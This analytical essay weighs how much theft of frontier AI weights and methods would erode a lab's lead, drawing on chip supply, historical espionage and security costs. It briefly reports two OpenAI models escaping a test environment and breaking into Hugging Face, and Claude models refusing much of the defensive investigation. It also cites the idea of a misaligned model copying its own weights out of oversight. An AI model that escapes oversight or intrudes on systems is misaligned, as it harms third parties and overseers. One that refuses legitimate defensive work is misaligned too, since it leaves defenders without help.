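The gap in chips will probably widen if export controls stay tight. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and thinks the share could be around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its entire domestic supply of advanced memory, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output that year. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026 and has committed to spending at least $542 billion more in the coming years (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

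A change in policy could undo much of this. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that chips and the tools to make them were the most important factor the United States could control. Chhabra is head of national security at Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in keeping chips from its Chinese competitors. Still, the testimony concedes that China has plenty of electricity and talent, so chips are the most likely limit on what it could do with a stolen model.

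### What a thief could do with a fifth of the chips

A hypothetical example shows which uses of a model this shortage of chips affects. A leader and a thief have the same model, but the leader has a million chips and the thief has 200,000. Each chip runs one copy.

| Use | What it takes | Leader | Thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating office work | As many copies as possible | 1,000,000 copies at work | 200,000 copies at work |
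| An AI research project | 6 million months of work by single copies | 6 months | 30 months |
| One hacking operation | 1,000 copies for two weeks | 0.1% of its chips | 0.5% of its chips |
| One dangerous recipe | One copy for a day | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

The leader gets five times as much office work done. The thief could take on as many tasks as the leader by giving each one a fifth of the compute, but the answers would be worse. By Ord's exchange rate, they would be like those from a model with about a third as much pre-training.

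The research project would take the thief five times as long only if the work divided neatly among the copies, and research seldom does because some steps have to wait for others. If the pace rose only with the square root of the number of copies, the thief would need about 13 months instead of 30. But AI research also needs chips for experiments, and a thief with few chips would have to choose between running more copies and testing more of their ideas.

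A shortage of chips barely affects a thief's ability to hack. AISI paid $12.50 per hacking task to run Claude Opus 4.5, a cost that would seldom stop an intelligence agency. Instructions for making a nerve agent are just as dangerous whether the thief can run one copy of the model or a million. Defence takes more chips, because a country has to check a great deal of software while an attacker can choose one target. The leader's extra chips would therefore help it repair its own systems faster, but would not stop the thief from attacking.

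If models came to need much more inference, chip supply would limit hacking too. A hundredfold increase in the compute for each task would leave the leader able to run 10,000 copies and the thief 2,000. The same 1,000-copy operation would then take up half of the thief's capacity. Ord's argument is strongest for such models.

For now, even a small share of the world's chips can run many copies of a model. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* cites the group's October estimate, which suggests that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. A country with a tenth of that memory could run 3 million to 17 million.

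### What a better method is worth

Stolen methods can make up for a shortage of chips. If training a model takes 100,000 chips three months, a rival that steals a method that halves the compute required can train it in the same time with 50,000. For a country that cannot buy more chips, stealing methods may be the quickest way to get more out of the chips it has.

A method that makes a model cheaper to train doesn't always make it cheaper to run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat ways of running models more efficiently as a separate kind of secret. These secrets might be the most useful to a thief who already had the weights, because they would reduce the costs that Ord describes.

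From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, a gain of nearly threefold a year. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still put the yearly gain at about threefold, and Moonshot claims a similar gain for Kimi K3.

In 2024, Aschenbrenner argued that American labs' secrets could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times more compute, far more than the roughly threefold increase in costs that he thought export controls imposed on Chinese labs. If methods improve at the historical rate of twofold every eight months, a lead of *m* months is worth a factor of 2^(*m*/8) in compute. His estimate would therefore require a lead of just over two years for a factor of 10 and nearly four and a half years for a factor of 100.

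Aschenbrenner expected a lead of years because American labs had stopped publishing their best work, but most recent estimates put the gap at 4 to 8 months. If the whole gap came from better methods, stealing all of them would be worth a factor of only 1.4 to 2. The factor may be even lower, since some of the gap must come from the American labs' larger supply of chips. An estimate of 10 times therefore looks too high for today's gap.

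Stealing methods doesn't change the difference in chips. If the leader has seven times as many chips as the rival and its methods are twice as efficient, it has 14 times the effective compute. A complete theft of its methods reduces that to seven times, which helps the rival but doesn't make the two sides equal.

Averages can hide a single breakthrough, however, and Aschenbrenner was mainly worried about breakthroughs. He expected that labs would soon run short of training data and that Chinese labs would be stuck unless they learned how American labs had solved the problem. Reasoning models are the closest test of this so far. OpenAI released the first in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 only four months later, in January 2025. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give reasoning models as an example of an idea that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer, because the product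 shows that the idea works. Outsiders would have no such clue about a breakthrough that a lab used only internally, so stealing it could be worth much more than the average suggests.

### What the files leave out

To build a better model than the one it stole, a rival needs people who can judge which ideas deserve an expensive experiment, engineers who can keep tens of thousands of chips working together, and a data pipeline that collects, cleans and generates training material. Much of this depends on tacit knowledge, which people use but haven't written down. Economists call the ability to use knowledge taken from others absorptive capacity, and it mattered in earlier industries too.

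The final training run, which produces the weights, is a small part of the work. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* describes it as the end of a long and costly process of exploration. A thief can learn from the weights which design the lab settled on, but not which alternatives it tried or why they failed. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on compute for the final run of its V3 model, a figure that excluded earlier research and experiments. Analysts cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

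A company that can learn from the leaders should need fewer experiments, leaving more of its research compute for the final training run. Epoch AI found that MiniMax did put a larger share into the final run but Z.ai did not, and it calls the evidence inconclusive. This makes it hard to say how much experimenting a thief could skip by reading a lab's internal notes.

Even running a stolen model can take skill. In the online discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one participant guessed that reconstructing a model from its weights alone could take one person anywhere from many months to millions of years, depending on how much of the design was new. The same participant recalled that outsiders needed a fair amount of effort to get Google's Gemma model working properly, even with a paper describing it and some faulty code. Others in the discussion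 pointed out that a thief who reached the weights would probably take much of the code as well.

A rival may have more trouble with the hardware than with the stolen model's design. Anthropic has its own software for spreading work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and Forlini reports that the company says this took years of investment to build. In China, Huawei now supplies more AI computing power than Nvidia, at least on paper. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and prone to bugs. A Chinese agency might need months to get a stolen model running efficiently on those chips.

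But Chinese labs already have many of the skills a thief would need. Moonshot, for example, trained Kimi K3 and sells access to it. Tacit knowledge therefore protects the American lead much less against China than against North Korea or Iran, if the Chinese agency that steals a model shares it with a good lab.

### Whether a stolen AI researcher would fill the gap

The weights of an automated AI researcher would contain much of the research skill that a thief normally can't steal, such as choosing experiments well, writing the code to run them and interpreting the results. A rival that stole the weights would have the current model and could also use it to make the next one, for example by asking it to build a data pipeline or adapt a model to Huawei's chips.

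Stolen weights might also give the rival the lab's secrets. Banerjee suggests in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that if OpenAI trained a model on its internal documents, a thief could extract the company's methods by asking the model about them.

Banerjee imagines a model that makes AI research five times as fast. If a rival whose methods were ten months behind stole such a model and had enough chips, it could do ten months of research in two. The leader would also do ten months of research in that time, so the rival would still be behind, but by two months instead of ten. That would leave the leader far less time to test a system before the rival has something similar.

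The rival would still need chips for experiments, which take up most of the compute that labs spend on research. A better researcher wastes fewer experiments, but most ideas about training still need to be tested. A rival with a seventh of the leader's chips might have excellent ideas but a long queue of experiments. So stealing a model that can do research would largely answer the objection about skills, but not the one about compute.

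No lab is known to have such a system yet. Claude leads about 26% of Anthropic's research and development, according to Huxiu. If that share also took 26% of the time, and Claude did it instantly, the work as a whole would go only about 35% faster, because people would still have to do the other 74%. A thief who took today's best model would still need a strong research team.

Stealing a model may transfer more of a lab's lead within a few years, because labs are working to have models take over more of the research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the company's stock-market filing to mean that AI that improves AI is the core of its business plan, and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it.

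### Thieves with other aims

Many possible thieves don't want to catch up with the frontier. Banerjee's list of reasons for stealing a model begins with two poor ones. A thief who sold public access to the model would probably lose money, because a state such as Russia has too few chips to match OpenAI's prices. A thief who wanted to learn how to do AI research would learn little from the weights alone.

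Misuse is a better reason to worry about theft. A thief can retrain a stolen model to remove its safeguards and then use it for mass surveillance or to develop weapons, including biological ones. This takes far fewer chips than competing with OpenAI. The leader would stay as far ahead as before in general ability, but that lead would not reduce the danger it faces from misuse.

A thief could also sell the weights to another government. Banerjee thinks some buyers might pay more than $100 million, but doubts that the weights are worth much when free models are only a few months behind. An unreleased model that speeds up AI research would sell for more. A small country with good hackers but few chips might earn more by selling such a model to China than by running it.

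Someone who believes that AI should be free to all might publish the stolen weights. Banerjee considers this unlikely for a state, which would risk a diplomatic crisis if the victim identified the model. The developer could make its model easy to identify by training it to respond in a particular way to a secret passphrase. An activist might not care about being caught, and a single upload would end the leader's exclusive use of the model by letting every rival with the necessary chips run it.

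Banerjee also lists the model itself as a possible thief. An AI whose aims differ from its developer's might copy its weights to a computer where nobody is monitoring it.

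## What espionage did to earlier technological leads

The best-documented case of a stolen technological lead is the Soviet Union's theft of American atomic secrets. Soviet spies were fewer than one in a thousand of the people on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. They passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material, and two of them separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb.

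The stolen plutonium bomb design helped the Soviet Union get round a shortage of high-grade uranium ore, much as a stolen training method would help a country that is short of chips. An atomic bomb needs a critical mass, enough nuclear material to keep a chain reaction going. The simplest type fires one piece of uranium-235 into another, but the United States and its allies had bought up most of the world's high-grade ore, and extracting enough uranium-235 from poorer Soviet ore would have been slow and expensive. A reactor could turn the same ore into plutonium. The stolen design used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium inwards, which reduced the amount needed, because doubling the density cuts the critical mass to a quarter.

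Having two sources also reassured the Soviets that the design was not American disinformation. The leaders of their programme had reason to fear execution if the first test failed.

Spies had given the Soviets a bomb design but no finished bomb, so they still had to build their own reactors and processing plants to produce nuclear material. This had taken most of the effort in the Manhattan Project. Spies also supplied methods for separating uranium isotopes and plans of an American plant. The US government helped too, by publishing the Smyth Report, an official account of the project, within days of bombing Hiroshima. Thousands of Soviet engineers learned the basics of their new field from it.

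The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the Americans. In *Stalin and the Bomb*, the historian David Holloway estimates that it would have taken another two or three years without espionage. Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn*, is less sure that espionage saved any time, because the Soviets laboriously checked everything their spies sent, but he grants that it spared them a lot of uncertainty. Holloway's figure is an expert's judgement rather than a calculation, but his view is more plausible because checking a design is normally quicker than inventing one.

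The exclusive-period formula fits this case well. The physicist Klaus Fuchs handed over the bomb design in June 1945, a month before the first American test, so the time until theft (T) was effectively zero. The Soviets needed about four years to put the material to use (A), and Holloway estimates that they would have needed six or seven on their own (L). This early theft therefore shortened the American monopoly by a third or a little more.

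Those two or three years may have mattered a great deal. While the American atomic monopoly lasted, Stalin refused to support Kim Il Sung's plan to invade South Korea, fearing that the United States would intervene. In 1950 he agreed, partly because he thought Soviet atomic weapons would keep the Americans out.

### What the United States did with its monopoly

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan within a month of its first test, and Soviet spying could not undo that. It remained the only nuclear power for four years but never used the bomb again. It did not attack the Soviet Union or force it to abandon its own programme. In 1946, it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control atomic energy and the United States would eventually give up its bombs, but the Soviets rejected the plan. The monopoly did not stop them from tightening their hold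 on Eastern Europe or from blockading West Berlin in 1948.

The American advantage was smaller than the word "monopoly" implies. In mid-1948 the United States had only about 50 bombs, while the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. A surprise attack on a recent ally would also have been hard to justify to the American public. American officials also thought they had more time. Shortly before the Soviet test, the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date.

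This history is evidence against the assumption that a country with a decisive weapon will use it to dominate its rivals before they catch up. The monopoly had value, as Stalin's caution over Korea suggests, but mostly as a deterrent, and a deterrent lasts only as long as the rival lacks the same weapon. A country leading in AI is likely to make more use of a period of exclusive access, because it can use AI for research, business and software repair without attacking anyone.

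### East Germany's stolen electronics

East Germany used espionage to try to catch up across its whole economy. Between 1968 and 1989, the foreign intelligence arm of the Stasi, its secret police, recorded 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information from informants in the West in a database. The database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck, and two economists later used it to measure what the spying achieved.

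Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, estimate that the ratio of East German to West German total factor productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War without industrial espionage. Total factor productivity is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. By that estimate, an East German industry that had reached 40% of the West German level would have reached only about 35% without espionage.

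A working paper of the same name describes the method in more detail. Glitz and Meyersson (2017) used the Stasi's keywords to sort the material into 16 industrial sectors, then tested whether sectors that received more stolen information narrowed the gap with West Germany faster. The Stasi might have sent more spies after technologies in which East Germany was already improving. To reduce this problem, Glitz and Meyersson repeated the test, first using only informants who were in place at the start of the period, and then using the moments when an informant suddenly stopped reporting. Both versions gave somewhat larger effects.

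In "Industrial Espionage and Productivity", a 2017 study of East German spying, about two thirds of the information that could be assigned to a sector concerned computers and electronics. In 1989, West Germany's electronics sector was about 5.2 times as productive as East Germany's. The paper estimates that it would have been 6.6 times as productive without the spying. Twenty years of theft had kept the gap from growing much wider but had not come close to closing it.

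East Germany stole finished products as well as instructions for making them. By 1970, its engineers had acquired and reverse-engineered more than a dozen Western computers, including the IBM 360, and by 1973 the state company Robotron was building 80 to 100 computers a year. In November 1986, the head of the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for samples of a 1-megabit memory chip and documents about it. Informants delivered manufacturing information and a sample in mid-1988. The sample showed the engineers what to aim for, but they still needed a factory that could make such chips reliably.

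The benefits were largest in sectors already close to the West German frontier, probably because these had the most absorptive capacity. A stolen document can supply what is missing when an industry nearly knows how to make something, but an industry that is far behind may not understand it.

A relatively small number of high-quality items produced most of the benefit, so the number of pages or terabytes stolen is a poor measure of the damage.

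Glitz and Meyersson find that stolen information also tended to displace East Germany's own research, which they measure by patent applications. The historian Kristie Macrakis considers the whole programme a failure because the secrecy of espionage clashed with the openness that science needs. Glitz and Meyersson disagree, since East German productivity was higher than it would have been without the stolen information. Both views are consistent with theft helping a country stay close to the leader while making it less able to overtake.

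### What theft has cost American companies

The Stasi's files indicate what a thief gains. The fullest evidence of what the victim loses comes from *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026), which covers 164 publicly known attempts to steal secrets from US firms between 1995 and 2024. It attributes 129 of these to China. The secrets reached someone who could benefit from them in 126 cases, and the other 38 attempts failed. In one of the failed attempts, a technical director at the paint company Valspar copied its trade secrets before leaving for a job at a competitor's Shanghai office. The authorities arrested him before he could deliver them.

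Kao and Tadepalli use an event study, which follows companies through the years before and after an event. In simplified form, their equation for a firm's revenue is:

log(revenue) = firm effect + industry-year effect + γₖ

The firm effect accounts for lasting differences in size between companies. The industry-year effect accounts for good and bad years across a whole industry, so the method compares each victim with untargeted firms in the same industry. γₖ is the remaining effect of the theft *k* years after it began. It was not falling before the theft, as it would have been if the victims had already been in decline.

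| Outcome | After a successful theft | After a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of the targeted firm | Down about 40% within five years | No significant change |
| Its research spending | Down by a similar amount, but more gradually | No significant change |
| US exports in the targeted sector | Down about 40% after ten years | No decline |
| Chinese exports in the targeted sector | Down at first, then recovering | Up |

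Comparing successful thefts with failed ones makes the result on revenue much more convincing. Spies had targeted both groups of companies, and the two looked alike beforehand, but only the companies that lost their secrets shrank. Still, a badly run company might be both easier to steal from and more likely to decline anyway. The evidence on research spending is weaker, because a direct test could not statistically distinguish the two groups.

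The export figures are the least certain. Three months earlier, a draft of the same paper (Kao and Tadepalli, 2025) put the fall in US exports at 60%, so the estimate is sensitive to the method. World exports in the targeted sectors fell by about 10%, and China did not visibly gain market share. The stolen technology presumably helped someone. A Chinese company might have used it to replace imports at home, which would not appear in export figures. Kao and Tadepalli could link only 27 cases to a publicly traded suspect company, too few to measure the thieves' gains directly.

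The 164 cases are also limited to thefts that somebody detected and made public. Thieves who were never caught may have been more skilled or taken less important secrets. Kao and Tadepalli say they cannot describe the typical theft. Even within their sample, the lost revenue was concentrated in the cases where victims claimed the largest damages.

Revenue also fell most in industries that spend relatively little on research. Kao and Tadepalli favor the explanation that stolen technology goes out of date sooner in fast-moving industries, though they acknowledge others. If they are right, an AI lab might lose less when one model is stolen than a paint company loses when someone steals a formula it has sold for decades. But a lab can only stay ahead of a thief if it keeps paying for research, and a theft that cuts its revenue could make that harder.

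The thieves in these cases usually took a recipe or a design, and sometimes just business information. For example, an employee of the sprinkler manufacturer Orbit Irrigation gave the company's pricing strategy to a Chinese competitor, which used it to undercut Orbit.

The victims barely changed how openly they worked. They were no less likely to patent with inventors in China, hire Chinese science and engineering graduates or do business there. Their executives seldom mentioned the theft to investors, even after it became public. Kao and Tadepalli could not observe internal access controls, so some firms may have tightened their security. They suggest that companies may be protecting their share price or overconfident about their technological lead, and that managers may play down failures on their own projects. AI labs have similar incentives, so they might not respond much to a theft unless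 someone outside the company demanded it.

### Stolen plans for a stealth fighter

In 2007, 2009 and 2011, Chinese hackers entered Pentagon servers and gained access to about 50 terabytes of data, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also obtained an American F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia in 1999, and recruited engineers who had worked for Western aerospace organisations and knew how such aircraft were made.

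*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that espionage helped China surprisingly little. The American F-22 fighter entered service in 2005, about 20 years after the project began. China's equivalent, the J-20, took about as long and entered service in 2017, with weaker engines and a shape that was easier to detect. The paper cites estimates of $100 million to $120 million for each J-20, against about $143 million for an F-22. That is a saving of 16% to 30% (the paper gives 14% to 20%), which is modest for a country that had skipped so much of the research.

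They contrast this with HMS Dreadnought, the British battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete in 1906. Germany had comparable ships within three to five years, even though its navy had ignored early intelligence about the design. It could use its existing steel and chemical industries, and the knowledge needed was simple enough to write down. Modern weapons need laboratories, test facilities and workers with years of experience on that kind of weapon. Soviet spies learned how the United States made quiet submarine propellers, for example, but Soviet machine tools could not cut metal accurately enough to make them. The Soviet Union eventually bought suitable machines from a Toshiba subsidiary, in breach of Western export controls. Smuggled chips would similarly give someone who had stolen an AI model the equipment needed to run it.

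Tiny errors can also ruin a modern weapon. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. In an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, Mauro Gilli pointed out that stolen designs may be out of date or may leave out how to produce certain materials. The United States itself lost the knowledge of how to make a material used in its nuclear warheads. When it needed more, few records remained and nearly all the experts had left. Making the material again took ten years and more than $90 million.

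China has made progress since 2019. Defence Blog's *China closes gap with U.S. in fifth-gen fighter race* reports that its air force has at least 300 J-20s, and Ahlawat cites a British think tank's estimate that it could have up to 1,000 by 2030. The WS-15, the engine designed for the aircraft, may also be ready. Gilli and Gilli treated the engine as China's most glaring weakness, but Army Recognition's *China's J-20A stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines* (2026) describes pictures from January of a J-20A with exhausts that match the WS-15. Gilli and Gilli claimed only that China could not catch up quickly or cheaply by copying, and the long wait for an engine supports them.

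The comparison with the Dreadnought is weaker. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) argues that the battleship mostly combined existing technologies, whereas stealth required new research. Precision-guided weapons would be a closer modern parallel, and China seems to have mastered those more easily. On this view, how hard a weapon is to copy depends more on the technology than on the period. China's nuclear submarines may be a counterexample among the most complex weapons. CSIS's *Does China's New J-20 Stealth Fighter Have American Technology?* notes that China made them quieter in about half the time the United States and the Soviet Union had needed. CSIS suspects espionage, partly because China is usually slower with advanced technology, but this is an inference from the speed of the work.

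AI methods include both kinds of technology. The idea behind reasoning models was more like the Dreadnought, since DeepSeek soon had its own version. Managing a large training run is more like building a jet engine, because much of the skill comes from practice.

### Where model weights fit

Model weights are closest to a finished product, but they are unusually easy to copy. A country that captured an intact F-22 would have one aircraft, and could not build a second without mastering its materials, engines and software. Someone who steals a model's weights can copy them perfectly without understanding why the model works. Gilli and Gilli's argument therefore applies to building the next model, but much less to using the stolen one.

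The theft of silkworms from China is a better precedent, and one of the oldest. In the sixth century, according to the history that Glitz and Meyersson recount, two monks smuggled silkworm eggs out of China to the Byzantine Empire, probably inside bamboo canes. The theft broke China's monopoly on making silk, and silk became one of the Byzantine Empire's most profitable goods. Silkworms multiply by themselves, so the Byzantines did not need to know how the worms make their thread. They did need mulberry leaves to feed the worms, as a thief needs chips to run a stolen model. Unlike silkworms, though, a frontier model may be outdated within a year.

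Algorithmic secrets are more like the bomb design or the instructions for making a memory chip, because a thief has to build something with them. The earlier cases are therefore a reasonable guide to what happens when they are stolen. Theft saves time, especially for a rival that is already close, but the leader usually keeps part of its lead.

These cases probably understate the damage that stealing model weights would do. The Soviets had the bomb design before the first American test and still needed four years to build a bomb. A capable Chinese lab with suitable chips might need only weeks or months to get a stolen model running. A leading lab whose weights were stolen on the day training ended would then have a far shorter monopoly than the United States had on the bomb after 1945.

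## The case for speed and the cost of security

Some people accept that a rival could steal a leading lab's models but still think the lab should put speed before secrecy. Strict security takes staff and time away from research, and they believe a country that slows down will soon have little worth stealing.

### Outrunning the thief

A stolen model goes out of date when the leader trains a better one. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that the best American response to strong foreign competition is to innovate faster. Brookings is arguing against bans on Chinese models, but the point also applies to a leader who expects thefts, since a rival that steals every model still gets each one some months late.

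The recent pace of progress strengthens the case for speed. In November, METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). At that pace, a stolen model becomes obsolete in about half the time.

But a thief with enough chips also gains some of that speed if it steals a model that does AI research. Stolen training methods stay useful after the model is out of date, and even last year's model may find a software flaw that a hospital hasn't fixed.

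Building better models faster than a thief can catch up works best for a company that sells AI, because it mainly needs to have the best product on the market. This strategy works much less well for a government that fears what a rival could do with the current model.

### Security by accomplishment

The argument that secrecy hurts the country practising it goes back to the Cold War. In 1982, a US National Academies panel chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, examined whether open American science was helping the Soviet military. The Corson report found that the Soviet Union had acquired a good deal of American technology, but very little of it through universities or open scientific exchange. Scientists make progress by criticising and building on each other's results, so broad controls on sharing them would slow American research too. The panel preferred "security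 by accomplishment", which meant protecting the country by keeping its research ahead.

The Corson panel did accept restrictions on university research when a technology met four conditions:

- It was moving quickly from basic science to application.
- It had direct military uses, or had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques.
- It would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
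- The United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries with equally good controls.

Many of the methods used to train frontier models plausibly meet the first three conditions, but most of them probably fail the fourth, because Chinese labs do a lot of their own research. A breakthrough known only to one American lab would meet the fourth condition. By the panel's standards, a lab should closely guard a few discoveries and leave most of its research unrestricted.

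The panel was also defending open publication, which the leading labs have largely given up for their best work. Tighter security could still restrict free discussion between their own teams. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that a lab could protect a breakthrough without ending that discussion, because probably only dozens of people need to know the details. He points to quantitative trading firms. Several people told him that an hour's conversation could give a competitor enough to wipe out their firm's advantage, yet these firms keep their secrets. But trading firms seldom face a foreign state's best spies, so their example is better evidence that labs could stop ordinary leaks than that they could stop Chinese spies.

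Aschenbrenner also gives an example in which secrecy helped. In 1940, the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded a reluctant Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could work in a nuclear reactor. Early the next year, the German physicist Walther Bothe made a faulty measurement and concluded that graphite was unsuitable. The Germans could not check his result against Fermi's, and they chose heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner thinks this mistake doomed the German bomb project. That is probably too strong, since the project always had far fewer resources than the Manhattan Project, but withholding one paper did the Americans very little harm.

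### Winning through wide use

A rival's copy of a model does less harm to a country that benefits from AI mainly by using it widely. Advocates of American open-weight models often make this argument. In July, more than 200 companies and organisations signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which says US leadership will be judged "not by one frontier AI model" but by whether AI spreads into every sector. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan also supports open models, partly because American ones could become global standards.

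A thief who copies a model doesn't get the factories that have reorganised their work around it, the software that other companies have built on it or the customers who rely on it. Brookings cites Linux and Android as open systems that became the basis of very profitable products.

Wide access can also help defenders. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked Claude models to help investigate, but the models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one. According to Brookings, the company made progress only after switching to a version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China.

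However, a developer can spread its model widely without publishing the weights, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, and it could give trusted investigators a version with fewer restrictions. The letter's signatories acknowledge that a developer can't take weights back after releasing them. They also argue against relying on closed models alone because hackers can breach them, but that risk is equally a reason to protect closed models better.

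Many signatories would profit from more open models because they sell chips, cloud services or software to run them. OpenAI and Google also signed, but they keep the weights of their best models private, so they evidently think exclusive control has some value even with wide use.

If the aim is economic growth, wide use is a strong reason not to worry much about theft. But wide use helps little if a government's advantage lies in knowing about software flaws its rivals have not found. Brookings expects people to adopt the best models wherever they come from, so even in business, a rival that stole a leading model and gave it away could take customers from the model's developer.

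### Speed as a source of stability

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that a faster race could be safer for the world. She thinks the most dangerous period comes before AGI arrives, when governments know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are.

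Kreps builds on Robert Jervis's idea of the security dilemma, in which one country acts to protect itself and others arm in response because they can't tell whether the act is defensive. She sees this in the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. AI could make the problem worse, because nobody can count models by satellite as they can missiles. Reaching AGI sooner would shorten the uncertain period. AGI could then help governments forecast how a rival would read a blockade or how sanctions would spread through an economy, which might prevent wars that neither side wants.

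Kreps assumes that governments can follow one another's progress through published tests, the amount of compute used and similar signs. She acknowledges that a country may prefer to hide its progress if it thinks its rival will do the same. Speed does not remove that temptation, and it makes estimates of a rival's abilities go out of date sooner.

In the same collection, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues that speed is dangerous because it leads companies to cut corners. He notes that labs had sometimes held back finished models for many months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers only days or weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all said in their policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did so. Brundage also thinks labs are far from ready to stop state hackers, so faster development could put more powerful models behind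 the same weak defences.

Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, whereas Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 AI would do nearly all valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people. On Brundage's timeline, the uncertain period would be short even without extra speed, so hurrying would help less. Kreps's proposal also does not require weak security, because a lab can publish its test results and still protect its model weights.

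### What strong security would cost

The strictest security would change where researchers work and whom they can talk to. Aschenbrenner lists data centres cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases, offices built for secret government work, security clearances, and a rule that several people must approve code before anyone can run it. The data centres that run finished models would need the same protection as those that train them, because they also hold copies of the weights.

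A senior security expert told Aschenbrenner that even after a crash security programme by a private lab, China could probably still steal the weights if that were its top priority. The expert said only something close to a government project could bring the chance below 10%. But Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations warns in *The AI Balance of Power* that if the government oversteps in its relationship with the labs, it would slow innovation and make other countries trust American technology less.

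Lisa Thiergart helps lead the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people who want to give American labs the option of SL5 security. In her talk *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), she explained why the usual government methods may not suit AI labs. Many of the labs' technical staff are not US citizens, and some of them would be very hard to replace. Government clearances take too long, few engineers want to move to a remote desert site, and the strict compartmentalisation used in secret programmes would cause a "prohibitive" loss of productivity.

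Thiergart also says that nobody yet knows whether a lab could keep running models for customers at SL5. A data centre with no outside connection can't answer requests over the internet. A lab might have to keep its newest model in an isolated facility and sell only older models from ordinary data centres, which would cost it revenue.

Safety researchers would also lose time. They learn a great deal from testing the most capable model available, trying different safety training on it and looking for ways around its safeguards. With tight security, fewer of them could use that model, and each experiment might need approval. Researchers who study a model's internal workings often need to export large amounts of data, which security staff would have to inspect in case it revealed the weights. The lab might also bar safety researchers from using the newest model as a research assistant. These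 delays could be a serious loss, since time for safety work is one of the main benefits of a lead.

Estimates of the total slowdown are rough. Aschenbrenner uses 10%, but only as an example, and Thiergart gives no figure. A recent delay at Anthropic suggests that some security work does little to slow AI progress. The company postponed pre-training its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks. According to The Straits Times, the delay helped the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), by Eli Lifland, reports that forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect the postponement to delay dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The number of fixes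 does not show how serious the flaws were, and rebuilding a data centre would be far more disruptive than repairing software.

SL5 would probably take years to reach. In May 2025, the task force aimed to make it available within three years. Thiergart thought the work needed to happen within one or two years and was already about three years late. Aschenbrenner's estimate is similarly long because some of the hardware is new and engineers will have to learn from their mistakes. Labs have made little visible progress since then. Thiergart informally estimated that most of them were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and 19 months later, outside reviews reportedly still placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3.

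Some of the experts RAND consulted for its 2024 report thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. If the second group is right, a lab could accept the delays and expense of security and still have its weights stolen.

### When the slowdown is worth it

Aschenbrenner answers the complaint about lost speed by saying that America would be better off with an advantage that grows at 90% of the present speed than with none because rivals instantly steal everything. Few people would disagree, but the comparison assumes that theft is certain and total without strong security and never happens with it.

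A break-even test can relax those assumptions. Let the leader's edge be worth 1 if it works at full speed and loses nothing. The chance of theft is *p* without strong security and *q* with it, a theft takes away a share *f* of the edge, and security leaves the leader with a fraction *r* of its speed. If the edge shrinks in proportion to the speed, security pays when:

r(1 − qf) > 1 − pf

The left side is the average value of the edge with security, and the right side is its value without it. All the numbers in the table are invented.

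| Case | p | q | f | r | With security | Without | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's comparison | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 | Yes |
| Theft likely and costly | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.70 | Yes |
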